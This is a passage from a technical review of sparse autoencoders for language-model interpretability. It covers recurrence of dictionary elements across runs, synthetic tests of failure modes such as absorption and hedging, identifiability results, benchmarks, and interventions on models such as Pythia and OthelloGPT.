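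This time, the plots of dead units and of agreement looked much more alike for the two kinds of data. The group dropped loss stickiness because it was the worst measure for telling full recovery from partial recovery. They very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron. At that ratio, the earlier model's 1,024 neurons would give 8,000 to 16,000 features, far below 100,000, but there is no evidence that the ratio stays the same in larger models.

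The group took the closer match as a sign that undertraining had caused the earlier discrepancy. That is plausible, because a small dictionary is easier to train fully. But they had changed both the language model and the synthetic data, and either change could have made the plots more similar. Training the original autoencoders for longer would have been a more direct test.

They also read the text on which the elements were most active. In a random sample of 31 elements, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so and one as possibly dead. Some of the others were very clear:

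- the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr"
- Greek letters
- the 9 in years such as 19xx
- commas after numbers

At least three elements not marked polysemantic also responded to unrelated words. One responded to "August" and "March" but also to "section", another to "parking" and "Im", and a third to "rational" and words about terrorists. That leaves about two thirds of the sample with a reasonably coherent description. The group estimated from a labelled subset that roughly 600 elements were easy to label.

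The sample is more informative than a list of chosen successes because it includes the failures. But the researchers labelled the elements themselves and had not yet compared them with neurons or random directions. The researchers listed this comparison as a next step, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT results show why it matters.

### Elements that recur and elements that don't

In June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs repeated the experiment on a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP. It was a poor language model. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct next token was about 0.6%, compared with about 4.6% for Conjecture's model of December 2022, although the two models were trained on different text.

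They looked at the whole distribution of matches, not only the average, and it had two peaks. One group of elements had nearly identical partners in a larger dictionary, with cosine similarities close to 1. The others had a best match of about 0.3, and few elements fell in between.

These recurring elements were not copies of single neurons. Cunningham and Riggs calculated how many neurons each element effectively involved, giving more weight to stronger connections. All but two of the recurring elements involved about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction does. This rules out the simple mistake of learning the neurons, but the runs could still have shared some other mistake.

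*Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a follow-up from the same month, shows that the weak matches are almost exactly what chance would produce. The scores below 0.5 have nearly the same distribution as scores between sets of random vectors of the same sizes. The paper also compares one dictionary with two larger ones. Elements that had a close match in one of the larger dictionaries usually had a close match in the other.

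The share of elements that recurred across runs fell from over 90% in a dictionary of 256 elements to under 25% in one of 4,096. Average agreement would therefore favour the smallest dictionary, even though larger ones found more recurring elements. If a quarter of the elements match perfectly and the rest score 0.3, the average is just under 0.5. Conjecture's disappointing average of 0.4 could have included a similar group of recurring elements, but nobody can tell without the distribution of scores.

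Agreement kept rising with longer training, and noticeably more elements passed a similarity of 0.9. But progress was so slow that Cunningham and Riggs could not tell whether the large dictionaries would ever fully agree.

Elements without a close match in another dictionary may still be meaningful. In Pythia-70M, Riggs found that most of them were nearly dead, with fewer than ten activations in 500,000 tokens, and that the rest tended to look more polysemantic than the recurring ones. But after training more dictionaries on more data, he found further elements that seemed meaningful and that another dictionary had missed.

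## Where sparse autoencoders miss known features: later synthetic tests

Comparing dictionaries cannot show which elements of a language model's dictionary are correct. From 2024 onward, several groups returned to synthetic data, where the true features are known, and made the data harder than Conjecture's. Their autoencoders often failed to recover the features, and most of the failures follow from the training loss.

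### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty shrinks every coefficient and can reduce those of weak features to zero. If the loss for an input of strength 2 is (2 − a)² + a, the best coefficient a is 1.5. With the same penalty, an input of strength 0.5 or less gets a coefficient of zero. MMCS compares only directions, so it does not measure either error.

According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey's remedy was to fine-tune the trained autoencoder without the L1 penalty. Later designs change the encoder instead. A gated autoencoder splits the encoder into one part that determines which elements are active and another that estimates how strongly they activate. The L1 penalty then needs to affect only the first part, according to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

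A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each vector and sets the rest to zero. It has no sparsity penalty, so shrinking the remaining coefficients brings no benefit. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so k is the average number kept per vector. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 2 stays at 2, whereas an ordinary ReLU with an offset of −0.5 would return 1.5.

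Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared L1 and TopK autoencoders on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network kept only 22 of the features. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 elements on the network's activation vectors, then refitted the coefficients without changing which elements were active. With about four active elements per vector, refitting raised the L1 coefficients by 22.5% and changed the TopK coefficients by only 0.05%.

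| Autoencoder | Active elements | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weak penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, strong penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

A feature counts as recovered here if some element has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. TopK with 13 active elements has the lowest error but the worst recovery, so removing shrinkage alone does not produce the right directions. Each feature is active in 5% of inputs, so an input contains about one of the 22 features on average, and 13 active elements are far too many.

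An element can match a feature's direction without responding to that feature. Bal also checked whether each matched element was active when its feature was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 never were, compared with 17 of 22 in a poor one. One cause is that the toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. If the score ignores signs, a single element can match both features in a pair, but it responds to only one of them because its coefficient cannot be negative.

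### Merged features

As with Hoyer's double bars, the L1 penalty favours a single element for features that occur together. If two perpendicular features are always active together at strength 1, the L1 sum is 2 with a separate element for each and √2 (about 1.41) with one element halfway between them.

That is hard to call an error, since the data never contain one feature without the other. It becomes a problem when the features also occur separately. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites Demian Till's work on this problem and gives the example of an autoencoder that learns an element for "red triangle" in addition to "red" and "triangle". A one-pass encoder can do this. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features and are always 0 or 1, the merged element can compute ReLU(√2(x₁ + x₂ − 1)), which is 1.41 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The separate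 elements can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are 0 when both are present. Reconstruction is perfect in every case, and the penalty is lower than with only the elements for "red" and "triangle". A larger dictionary only leaves more room for such combinations.

Researchers tested the idea in 2024 on a toy network with two dimensions and four features. The features formed two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and every input contained one from each pair. The network stored the members of a pair in opposite directions, so the four features lay along two perpendicular axes. Autoencoders trained on its activation vectors mostly learned the four diagonals, each of which represents a combination of one feature from each pair. When the two active features always had equal strength, only one of five runs found any true feature. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders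 learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

The L1 sum also explains the second result. If the strengths x and y vary independently between 0 and 1, the sum with the axes as elements is x + y, which averages 1. With the diagonals, it is √2 times the larger of the two, which averages 0.94. Although neither feature ever appeared on its own, the data still give a reason to prefer the axes, because the two coordinates are independent along the axes but not along the diagonals. An L1 penalty does not take this independence into account.

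The researchers then let three quarters of the inputs contain a single feature. The average L1 sum was then about 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the true features had the lower loss. The autoencoders found them more often, but still not reliably. The loss function doesn't explain the remaining failures, since training sometimes settled on a dictionary with a higher loss than the true features.

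### Absorption

Real features often form hierarchies, in which one occurs only when another does. For example, the feature for the word "short" occurs only when the feature for "starts with S" does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A is for Absorption*, using an L1 autoencoder with four elements and four perpendicular features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions. One feature was active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly.

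The researchers then made a single change, so that one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only together with the common one (the parent). The parent's element still pointed in exactly the right direction, but it switched off whenever the child was present. The child's element pointed along the sum of the two features, so it supplied the missing parent direction. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

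They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let δ, from 0 to 1, be the amount of the parent's direction that the child's element contains. When both features are present, the parent's coefficient falls to 1 − δ, and the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. The L1 sum for such an input is 2 − δ, so full absorption (δ = 1) minimizes it. In the toy data, both features are present in 5% of inputs and the parent alone in 20%, so full absorption lowers the average L1 sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the child's element to grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, its coefficient rises to 1.41 and the average falls only to 0.27, but full absorption still has the lowest loss.

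This dictionary would have an MMCS of 0.93, because three features have a perfect match and the child's best match is 0.71. The parent counts as fully recovered, although its dictionary element does not activate on a fifth of the parent's occurrences.

Small irregularities in the data weaken absorption but don't remove it. When the parent's strength varied slightly around 1, its element became weakly active again on inputs with both features, with a coefficient of 0.22 at strength 1, 0.12 at 0.9 and zero at 0.75. Absorption was also weaker, but still present, when 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent. TopK autoencoders absorb features too. They have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but they limit how many elements can be active, so representing two features with one element leaves room for another element.

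### Dictionaries that are too small

Absorption happens when both features have an element. Chanin and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the dictionary has too few elements for the features. They trained an autoencoder with a single element on two perpendicular features. Ideally, the element would represent one feature and ignore the other. It did so when the features were independent, but mixed them when they were correlated. This mixing, which the researchers call hedging, comes from the reconstruction error.

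Suppose the first feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the second in 10%. An element that points exactly along the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.1, all from the missing second feature. Tilting the element about 17 degrees toward the second feature makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the first is alone but much better when both are present, which lowers the average error to about 0.07. Because the second feature never occurs alone in this example, the tilt does not make the element active more often, so a stronger sparsity penalty cannot prevent it.

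If the second feature can also occur alone but is more likely to occur with the first, a strong enough penalty prevents the mixing. If it is less likely to occur with the first, the element acquires a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty doesn't help. In both cases, an autoencoder with an element for each feature learned them correctly despite the correlation.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
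|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure to use few elements | pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | one occurs only with the other | any correlation, positive or negative |
| With a larger dictionary | gets worse | gets better |

A matryoshka autoencoder, designed to counter absorption, trains several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first 128 elements must reconstruct the input by themselves, as must the first 512, and so on. A parent's element in the smallest dictionary cannot switch off, because no child's element is there to replace it. But the smallest dictionary is the most prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder weights in opposite directions, so they can be made to cancel. In a toy case with one parent and three children, giving the inner dictionary's loss a weight of 0.25 produced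 an almost perfect result. They also show that no single weight can balance every set of features.

Even a dictionary of the right size mixes correlated features if too few elements can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much this mixing lowers reconstruction error, using their dataset of 50 features with 11 active on average. When both were limited to five active elements, a trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

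Setting the limit too low is also hard to undo. Training that started with a limit of 2 and gradually raised it to 11 left many elements wrong, while training that started at 20 and came down to 11 found the correct features. It is therefore safer to start too high when the right number is unknown.

### What a one-pass encoder costs

Besides the loss and training, the one-pass encoder is another source of error. The amortization gap is the difference in quality between its coefficients and the best ones that full optimization could find. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return optimal coefficients for every activation vector.

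O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the standard encoder always has an amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once, even where sparse coding could find the exact answer. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, the encoder computes 16 values from 8 numbers, so before the ReLU those values can vary in only 8 independent ways, too few to give the right coefficients for every combination of features. The theorem does not establish the size of the gap, which may be small for a given dataset.

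Their experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and measured the correlation between true and inferred coefficients. When encoders were trained directly on the true coefficients, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one. When each method had to learn everything from 1,024 training vectors, sparse coding's coefficients scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder's, and its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

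Sparse coding's lead may come partly from the signs of the feature strengths. O'Neill and colleagues describe drawing these strengths from a standard normal distribution, which makes half of them negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot return a negative coefficient. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tests the two problems separately, with 4,096 features of either sign in 768 dimensions. It measures agreement between the dictionaries from two runs rather than their match to the true features.

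| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Agreement between dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 |
| TopK with negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.94 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlapping elements | 0.318 | 0.93 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The dictionary improved mostly because negative coefficients were allowed, and reconstruction improved mostly because of the extra encoder steps. These steps resemble ISTA's, but they use learned matrices and each keeps a fixed number of coefficients. Before this change, two runs with nearly the same dictionary activated quite different elements for the same input.

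### When recovery is provable

The simplest guarantee covers features that almost never occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that only the true directions minimize the loss as the chance of a feature being active approaches zero, provided the dictionary is large enough and no two features have a positive overlap. In this limit, an input contains at most one feature, so there are no co-occurring features to merge or absorb. The paper also finds that some features shrink or vanish when sparsity is lower.

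*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows each vector to have several active features, up to a fixed maximum, and does not assume that the total number of features is known. Under its conditions, the data determine the smallest set of features that can explain them. The conditions require at least as many data vectors as features, a far smaller minimum than Hillar and Sommer's formula gives. Like their theorem, this result does not guarantee that training will find those features.

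The main theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* concerns two autoencoders trained on the same data. Their dictionaries and coefficients nearly agree, apart from order and sign, if four things hold:

- Both reconstruct practically every vector accurately.
- Elements that are active in the same input, or in any two inputs taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Every element is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and any two elements sometimes occur in inputs that share nothing.
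- The coefficients vary enough in strength.

The second condition is a version of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing. For every relevant list of coefficients z and a small δ, the dictionary D must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

so the vector that the coefficients produce has almost the same length as the list itself. Two elements with a cosine similarity of 0.6 give a δ of 0.6. The classical property has to hold for every possible combination of elements, which is impractical to check. This version covers only combinations that occur in the data. Some such condition is necessary, because the same paper proves that for certain dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well with different active elements.

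A hierarchy breaks the third condition because any two inputs that share the child also share the parent, so the child is never the only thing they have in common. But the condition applies to the learned coefficients, and absorption changes those by switching off the parent's element when the child is present. The two elements are then never active together, and the condition can hold again. Two runs could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and agree closely on a dictionary that has absorbed the parent.

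### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Most of these tests isolate one problem in a handful of features. *SynthSAEBench* combines the problems at a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, many are correlated, and the most common occur up to several hundred times as often as the rarest. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. It would be about 0.2 for Conjecture's random directions, so individual features overlap no more than they did in 2022. But 34 features are active at a time instead of five, and their overlaps add up to roughly one and a half times as much interference.

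The standard test gives the autoencoder only 4,096 elements, since autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer elements than there are features. It treats each element as a detector for the feature closest to it. The best design, a matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The comparison is unequal because autoencoders don't get those labels, but the probes' score shows that nearly all the information is present in the vectors and that a simple linear readout can extract it.

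BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. All the detectors missed fewer occurrences but raised more false alarms when more elements were allowed to be active. The matryoshka autoencoders had high F1 but reconstructed the vectors relatively poorly.

The most surprising result is that the autoencoder with the best reconstruction, which used matching pursuit, was poor at detecting features. It picks its elements one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its detection got worse, which suggests that it used the accidental overlaps between features to fit the data. The five-step encoder did well, but it had one dictionary element for every feature. With one element for every four features, a more flexible encoder has many more ways to fit features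 that the dictionary lacks.

The ranking of designs is less certain than the gap between them and the probes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran four designs on the same benchmark with different training settings and scored them by MMCS.

| Design | MMCS, 20 active elements | MMCS, 100 active elements |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
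| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

In this study, the matryoshka design ranks last. The two studies use different settings and different scores, so either difference could explain the change in ranking. Dictionary elements that blend several features can also score well on mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), and every design scores higher with 100 active elements than with 20, although the true average is 34.

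### What made the 2022 data easy

Conjecture's result probably depended most on the assumption that features were nearly independent, which ruled out hierarchies and meant that few pairs of features often occurred together. The absorption experiment is the best evidence that this assumption matters, because the same autoencoder recovered features perfectly until one feature was made to depend on another, and then failed. Milder correlations seem to matter less. Full-sized dictionaries handled them in the hedging experiments, and strengthening them in *SynthSAEBench* lowered detection only slightly.

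Dictionary size also mattered, since hedging is less likely when there is at least one element per feature. The group also tuned the penalty against the true features, which helped it avoid settings that allow too few or too many active elements.

Extreme sparsity cannot explain the result, since most vectors were mixtures of features. About five features were active at a time, with small overlaps and positive strengths, so they produced little enough interference for a one-pass encoder to remove.

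## What later work on real models found about number, stability and use

Synthetic data can show which features an autoencoder misses, but not whether a trained language model has the kind of features the method assumes. At the start of 2023, the main evidence on this question was Conjecture's inconclusive trial on its own small model and the examples Yun and colleagues had picked from BERT. Two much fuller studies appeared that September and October.

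### The two studies of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues, who included Lee Sharkey, applied a modified version of the 2022 method to two public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mostly on the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons, and they stopped dividing the penalty by the dictionary size. They also used one matrix both to compute the coefficients and to rebuild the vector, which halves the memory and means that the same direction detects and represents a feature. They used a similar amount of data, 5 to 50 million activation vectors compared with Conjecture's 15 million.

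The move to the residual stream mattered because many dictionary elements still died when the group trained on MLP neurons. In a dictionary with twice as many elements as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable elements than neurons.

The group also compared automated readability scores for dictionary elements, single coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components, using 150 directions of each kind. Conjecture had listed this comparison as a next step. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and GPT-3.5 made the predictions. In the early layers, dictionary elements scored far higher than the other directions. By layer 4, independent components scored about as well, and in the final layer the dictionary had almost no advantage. The scoring method may partly explain this, since late elements are often easier to describe by the words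 they make the model predict, and GPT-4 did not see those words.

Readable elements did not capture everything in a layer. When the group replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the correct next token fell from 4% to 2.5%.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a far simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and far more data. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, over 500 times as many as Conjecture had used. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 elements, and the group studied one with 4,096 most closely. They kept the L1 penalty and the separate encoder and dictionary matrices, but subtracted a learned offset from each vector before encoding it. They also periodically revived dead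 units by resetting the encoder weights of long-inactive units to match vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This made better use of the dictionary, but it ruled out one of Conjecture's three checks, which treated dead units as a sign that a dictionary was too large.

The group had also tried classical dictionary learning but preferred the one-pass encoder, partly because it could handle billions of vectors and partly because it is less powerful. An iterative search might extract features that the model itself cannot recover from its activations, while the encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer and so should have similar limits. If so, the encoder's trouble with overlapping features matters less than it appears to in synthetic tests, though nobody has shown that its errors match the model's.

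One member of the team rated how interpretable samples were without knowing whether they came from dictionary elements or neurons. The samples covered the whole range of activity, not just the strongest examples, which had misled people interpreting BERT. The median score was 12 for the elements and 0 for the neurons, where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The test covered only 162 elements and neurons, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

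The weaker examples show that one element is less specific to Arabic script than its strongest examples suggest. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the element is active. Arabic's share of active tokens is 98% at high coefficients and 25% where the element is barely active. Even so, the element is much more specific than any neuron. The neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

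Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on dictionary learning, and sparse autoencoders in particular, while Anthropic was exploring them as one approach among several.

### Larger dictionaries split their elements

Base64 is a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The 512-element dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had one element for it, and the 4,096-element dictionary had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The group couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 elements had many more elements for base64. The group called this division of one element into several "feature splitting", where "feature" means what this report calls a dictionary element. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred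 elements responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them tightly clustered because they have similar effects on the model's output. A small dictionary would then summarize each cluster with one element, so choosing exactly the right size would matter less. They also allowed that there might be no right size, for instance if some features vary continuously and have no natural divisions.

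The L1 penalty could also produce splitting by itself, since it favors using one element for a frequent combination such as "the" in physics. Bricken and colleagues thought that the model probably does represent some such combinations. If it represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add the words likely to follow each, while a joint representation would let it predict the next word more precisely. Both explanations are plausible, and observing splitting isn't enough to show which is right.

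Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), again including Sharkey, tested the idea of an ideal set more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They defined a canonical set as unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller parts). They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 elements, and moved elements from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A drop in reconstruction error means that the added element supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means that it duplicates information already there.

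The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. A larger dictionary therefore splits features found in a smaller one and also picks up features that the smaller one missed.

To test whether the elements of large dictionaries are atomic, the group trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each of 49,152 elements from about four directions out of 2,304. The element for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of an element's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right element out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the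 elements of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain compositions, but it does not prove that the model lacks a feature for Einstein. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the elements, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Related features should also share directions if, as Bricken and colleagues suggested, they have similar effects. The finding about incompleteness is firmer. Together, the two results suggest that there is probably no one correct size that includes every feature and no compounds, because a larger dictionary adds missing features but also forms compounds.

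### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The Conjecture group had hoped that agreement between dictionaries would reveal the right size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured agreement on a much larger scale. They trained two autoencoders on an MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

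They paired the elements of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions. An element counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 elements. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 elements, they shared 30%.

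Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the elements in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every element had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have no match after eight. The dictionaries must therefore contain a core of elements that recur often and a large remainder that rarely do. Cunningham and Riggs had seen a similar split in their tiny model in 2023.

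Elements found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some with no match in another run were also easy to describe. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on a test of how well it predicted where the element was active, compared with an average of 0.72 for that dictionary size. Any single run evidently misses some patterns that a person would recognize.

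Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raised the overlap. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million vectors. A BatchTopK autoencoder matched 2% of the reference's elements under a strict criterion when trained on 5 million vectors, and 29% when trained on 50 million, though its reconstruction was already close to the reference's at both amounts. Conjecture used 15 million vectors, which is in the same range and supports Sharkey's suspicion that his group's autoencoders had not trained for long enough. But the Pythia runs shared only 42% of their elements after 8 billion tokens, so a shortage of data can't explain all of the disagreement.

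Ghosh and colleagues also proved that if the loss has a single best dictionary and training reaches it, runs with different amounts of data converge on the same dictionary as the data grow. Both conditions are in doubt for language models. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to training not reaching the best dictionary, since the loss is not convex and has many local minima.

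Instability between seeds could be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the elements that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These elements also lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur from run to run. Two runs can recover the same plane but different directions within it. Some properties may need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in GPT-2, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one set of directions for describing a circle. In such cases it would make more sense to study the whole subspace, because the unstable elements would divide it up in a misleading way.

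### What is left of choosing a size by agreement

Conjecture's method works only if agreement between dictionaries peaks at the right size. In the tests by Paulo and Belrose, agreement again fell as dictionaries grew, so the method would select the smallest one, which is also the least complete. Agreement also fell when more elements could be active at once, and it was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that reported over 90% agreement had used smaller dictionaries and the L1 design. The level of agreement therefore depends on the training method as well as the model. Higher agreement doesn't show that the L1 design is more accurate, because its runs can share the same errors.

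Cunningham and colleagues had looked for a different sign of the right settings by plotting the number of active elements against the unexplained variance as they changed the penalty. The curves were smooth, with no sharp bend that might have marked a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments.

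Agreement between runs is more useful for judging individual elements than whole dictionaries. An element that appears in nine runs out of nine is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but one that appears only once deserves more checking. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

### Changing the coefficients

A dictionary element can be easy to interpret and recur in every run but still reflect only patterns in the text, which the model may never use. A more direct test of whether the model uses an element is to change its coefficient and observe the effect on the output. The transformer studies of 2020 to 2022 did not include this test.

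Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which Pythia-410M should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the coefficients. Then they ran it on the original sentence and shifted each residual-stream vector x toward the recorded values for a chosen set F of dictionary elements:

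x′ = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

Here f_j is element j, c_j its coefficient in the original sentence and c̄_j its coefficient in the altered one. Adding the difference, instead of replacing the whole vector with a reconstruction, preserves whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The group added elements to F one at a time and measured how close the output came to the output for the altered sentence. The sparse dictionaries needed fewer elements and smaller changes to the vector than principal components did to get the same effect. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity was partly responsible for it. However, the sparser dictionaries ultimately could not bring the output as close to the target, because they reconstructed the vectors less accurately.

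Single elements also had sensible effects. Removing one that responds to apostrophes mostly lowered the model's score for a following "s". Bricken and colleagues fixed the Arabic element at its highest observed value while their model continued a list of numbers. In such tests, the generated text fitted their interpretation of the element. They also gave Claude only a description of when an element is active and asked it to distinguish the words that element promotes from random words. Claude was right 74% of the time for dictionary elements and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Dictionary training had used only the activation vectors, not what the model does with them afterwards, so it did not build in this match between when an element is active and which words it promotes.

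To test a dictionary as a whole, the group replaced all the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. The 4,096-element dictionary preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. However, a dictionary could miss thousands of rare features and still score well, because they add very little to the average loss.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

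Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. A language model described each element, then tried to identify which tokens in new examples activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

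Even a random network can yield elements for single words, and these are easy to describe. The group measured how many different tokens each element responded to. In trained models, elements in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. In random models, later-layer elements mostly responded to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023 when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. They could interpret the single-token elements but make little sense of the others.

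The scores therefore do not reflect a real difference. Heap and colleagues state that they don't claim autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Their result mainly weakens arguments that rest on average readability, including much of the case that Cunningham and colleagues made in 2023. It does not affect the intervention experiments, because a random network has no useful behavior to change.

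*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with restricted ones, in which each dictionary element stayed close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The restricted autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for readability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single element. On a test of whether editing coefficients could change one fact about a city without changing its other facts, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

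Elements restricted to stay close to their random starting directions could still learn a great deal. An element with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have one of 0.6 with nearly any direction that training prefers, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 58%, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Fixed random directions still detected concepts as well as trained ones in at least one setting, probably because, with so many elements, some will match any given concept by luck. Training clearly improves a dictionary, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that its elements are the model's features. The researchers call their results a critique of the evaluations and "not a verdict against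 SAEs".

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found problems with some of the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two of them measure how removing the elements linked to a concept affects a classifier. When many elements were removed, both scores got worse the longer an autoencoder trained. Ghosh and colleagues relied partly on these two scores to conclude that small amounts of data are often enough, so that part of their evidence is weak. The most reliable score in Chanin's audit tests for concepts in 113 datasets, but even it did not reliably distinguish close variants of one design.

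### A board game with known features

Researchers do have a partial list of features for one kind of transformer. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves from transcripts of the board game Othello, and linear probes can read the state of the board from its activation vectors. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the player's own piece or hold an opponent's piece, which gives 192 possible features. Probes can find 180 of them. In 2024 Robert Huben, a co-author of the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues, trained a sparse autoencoder on the same model and found only 9 dictionary elements that accurately identified a board feature. Runs with different seeds found similar features, mostly near the center and in the corners of the board.

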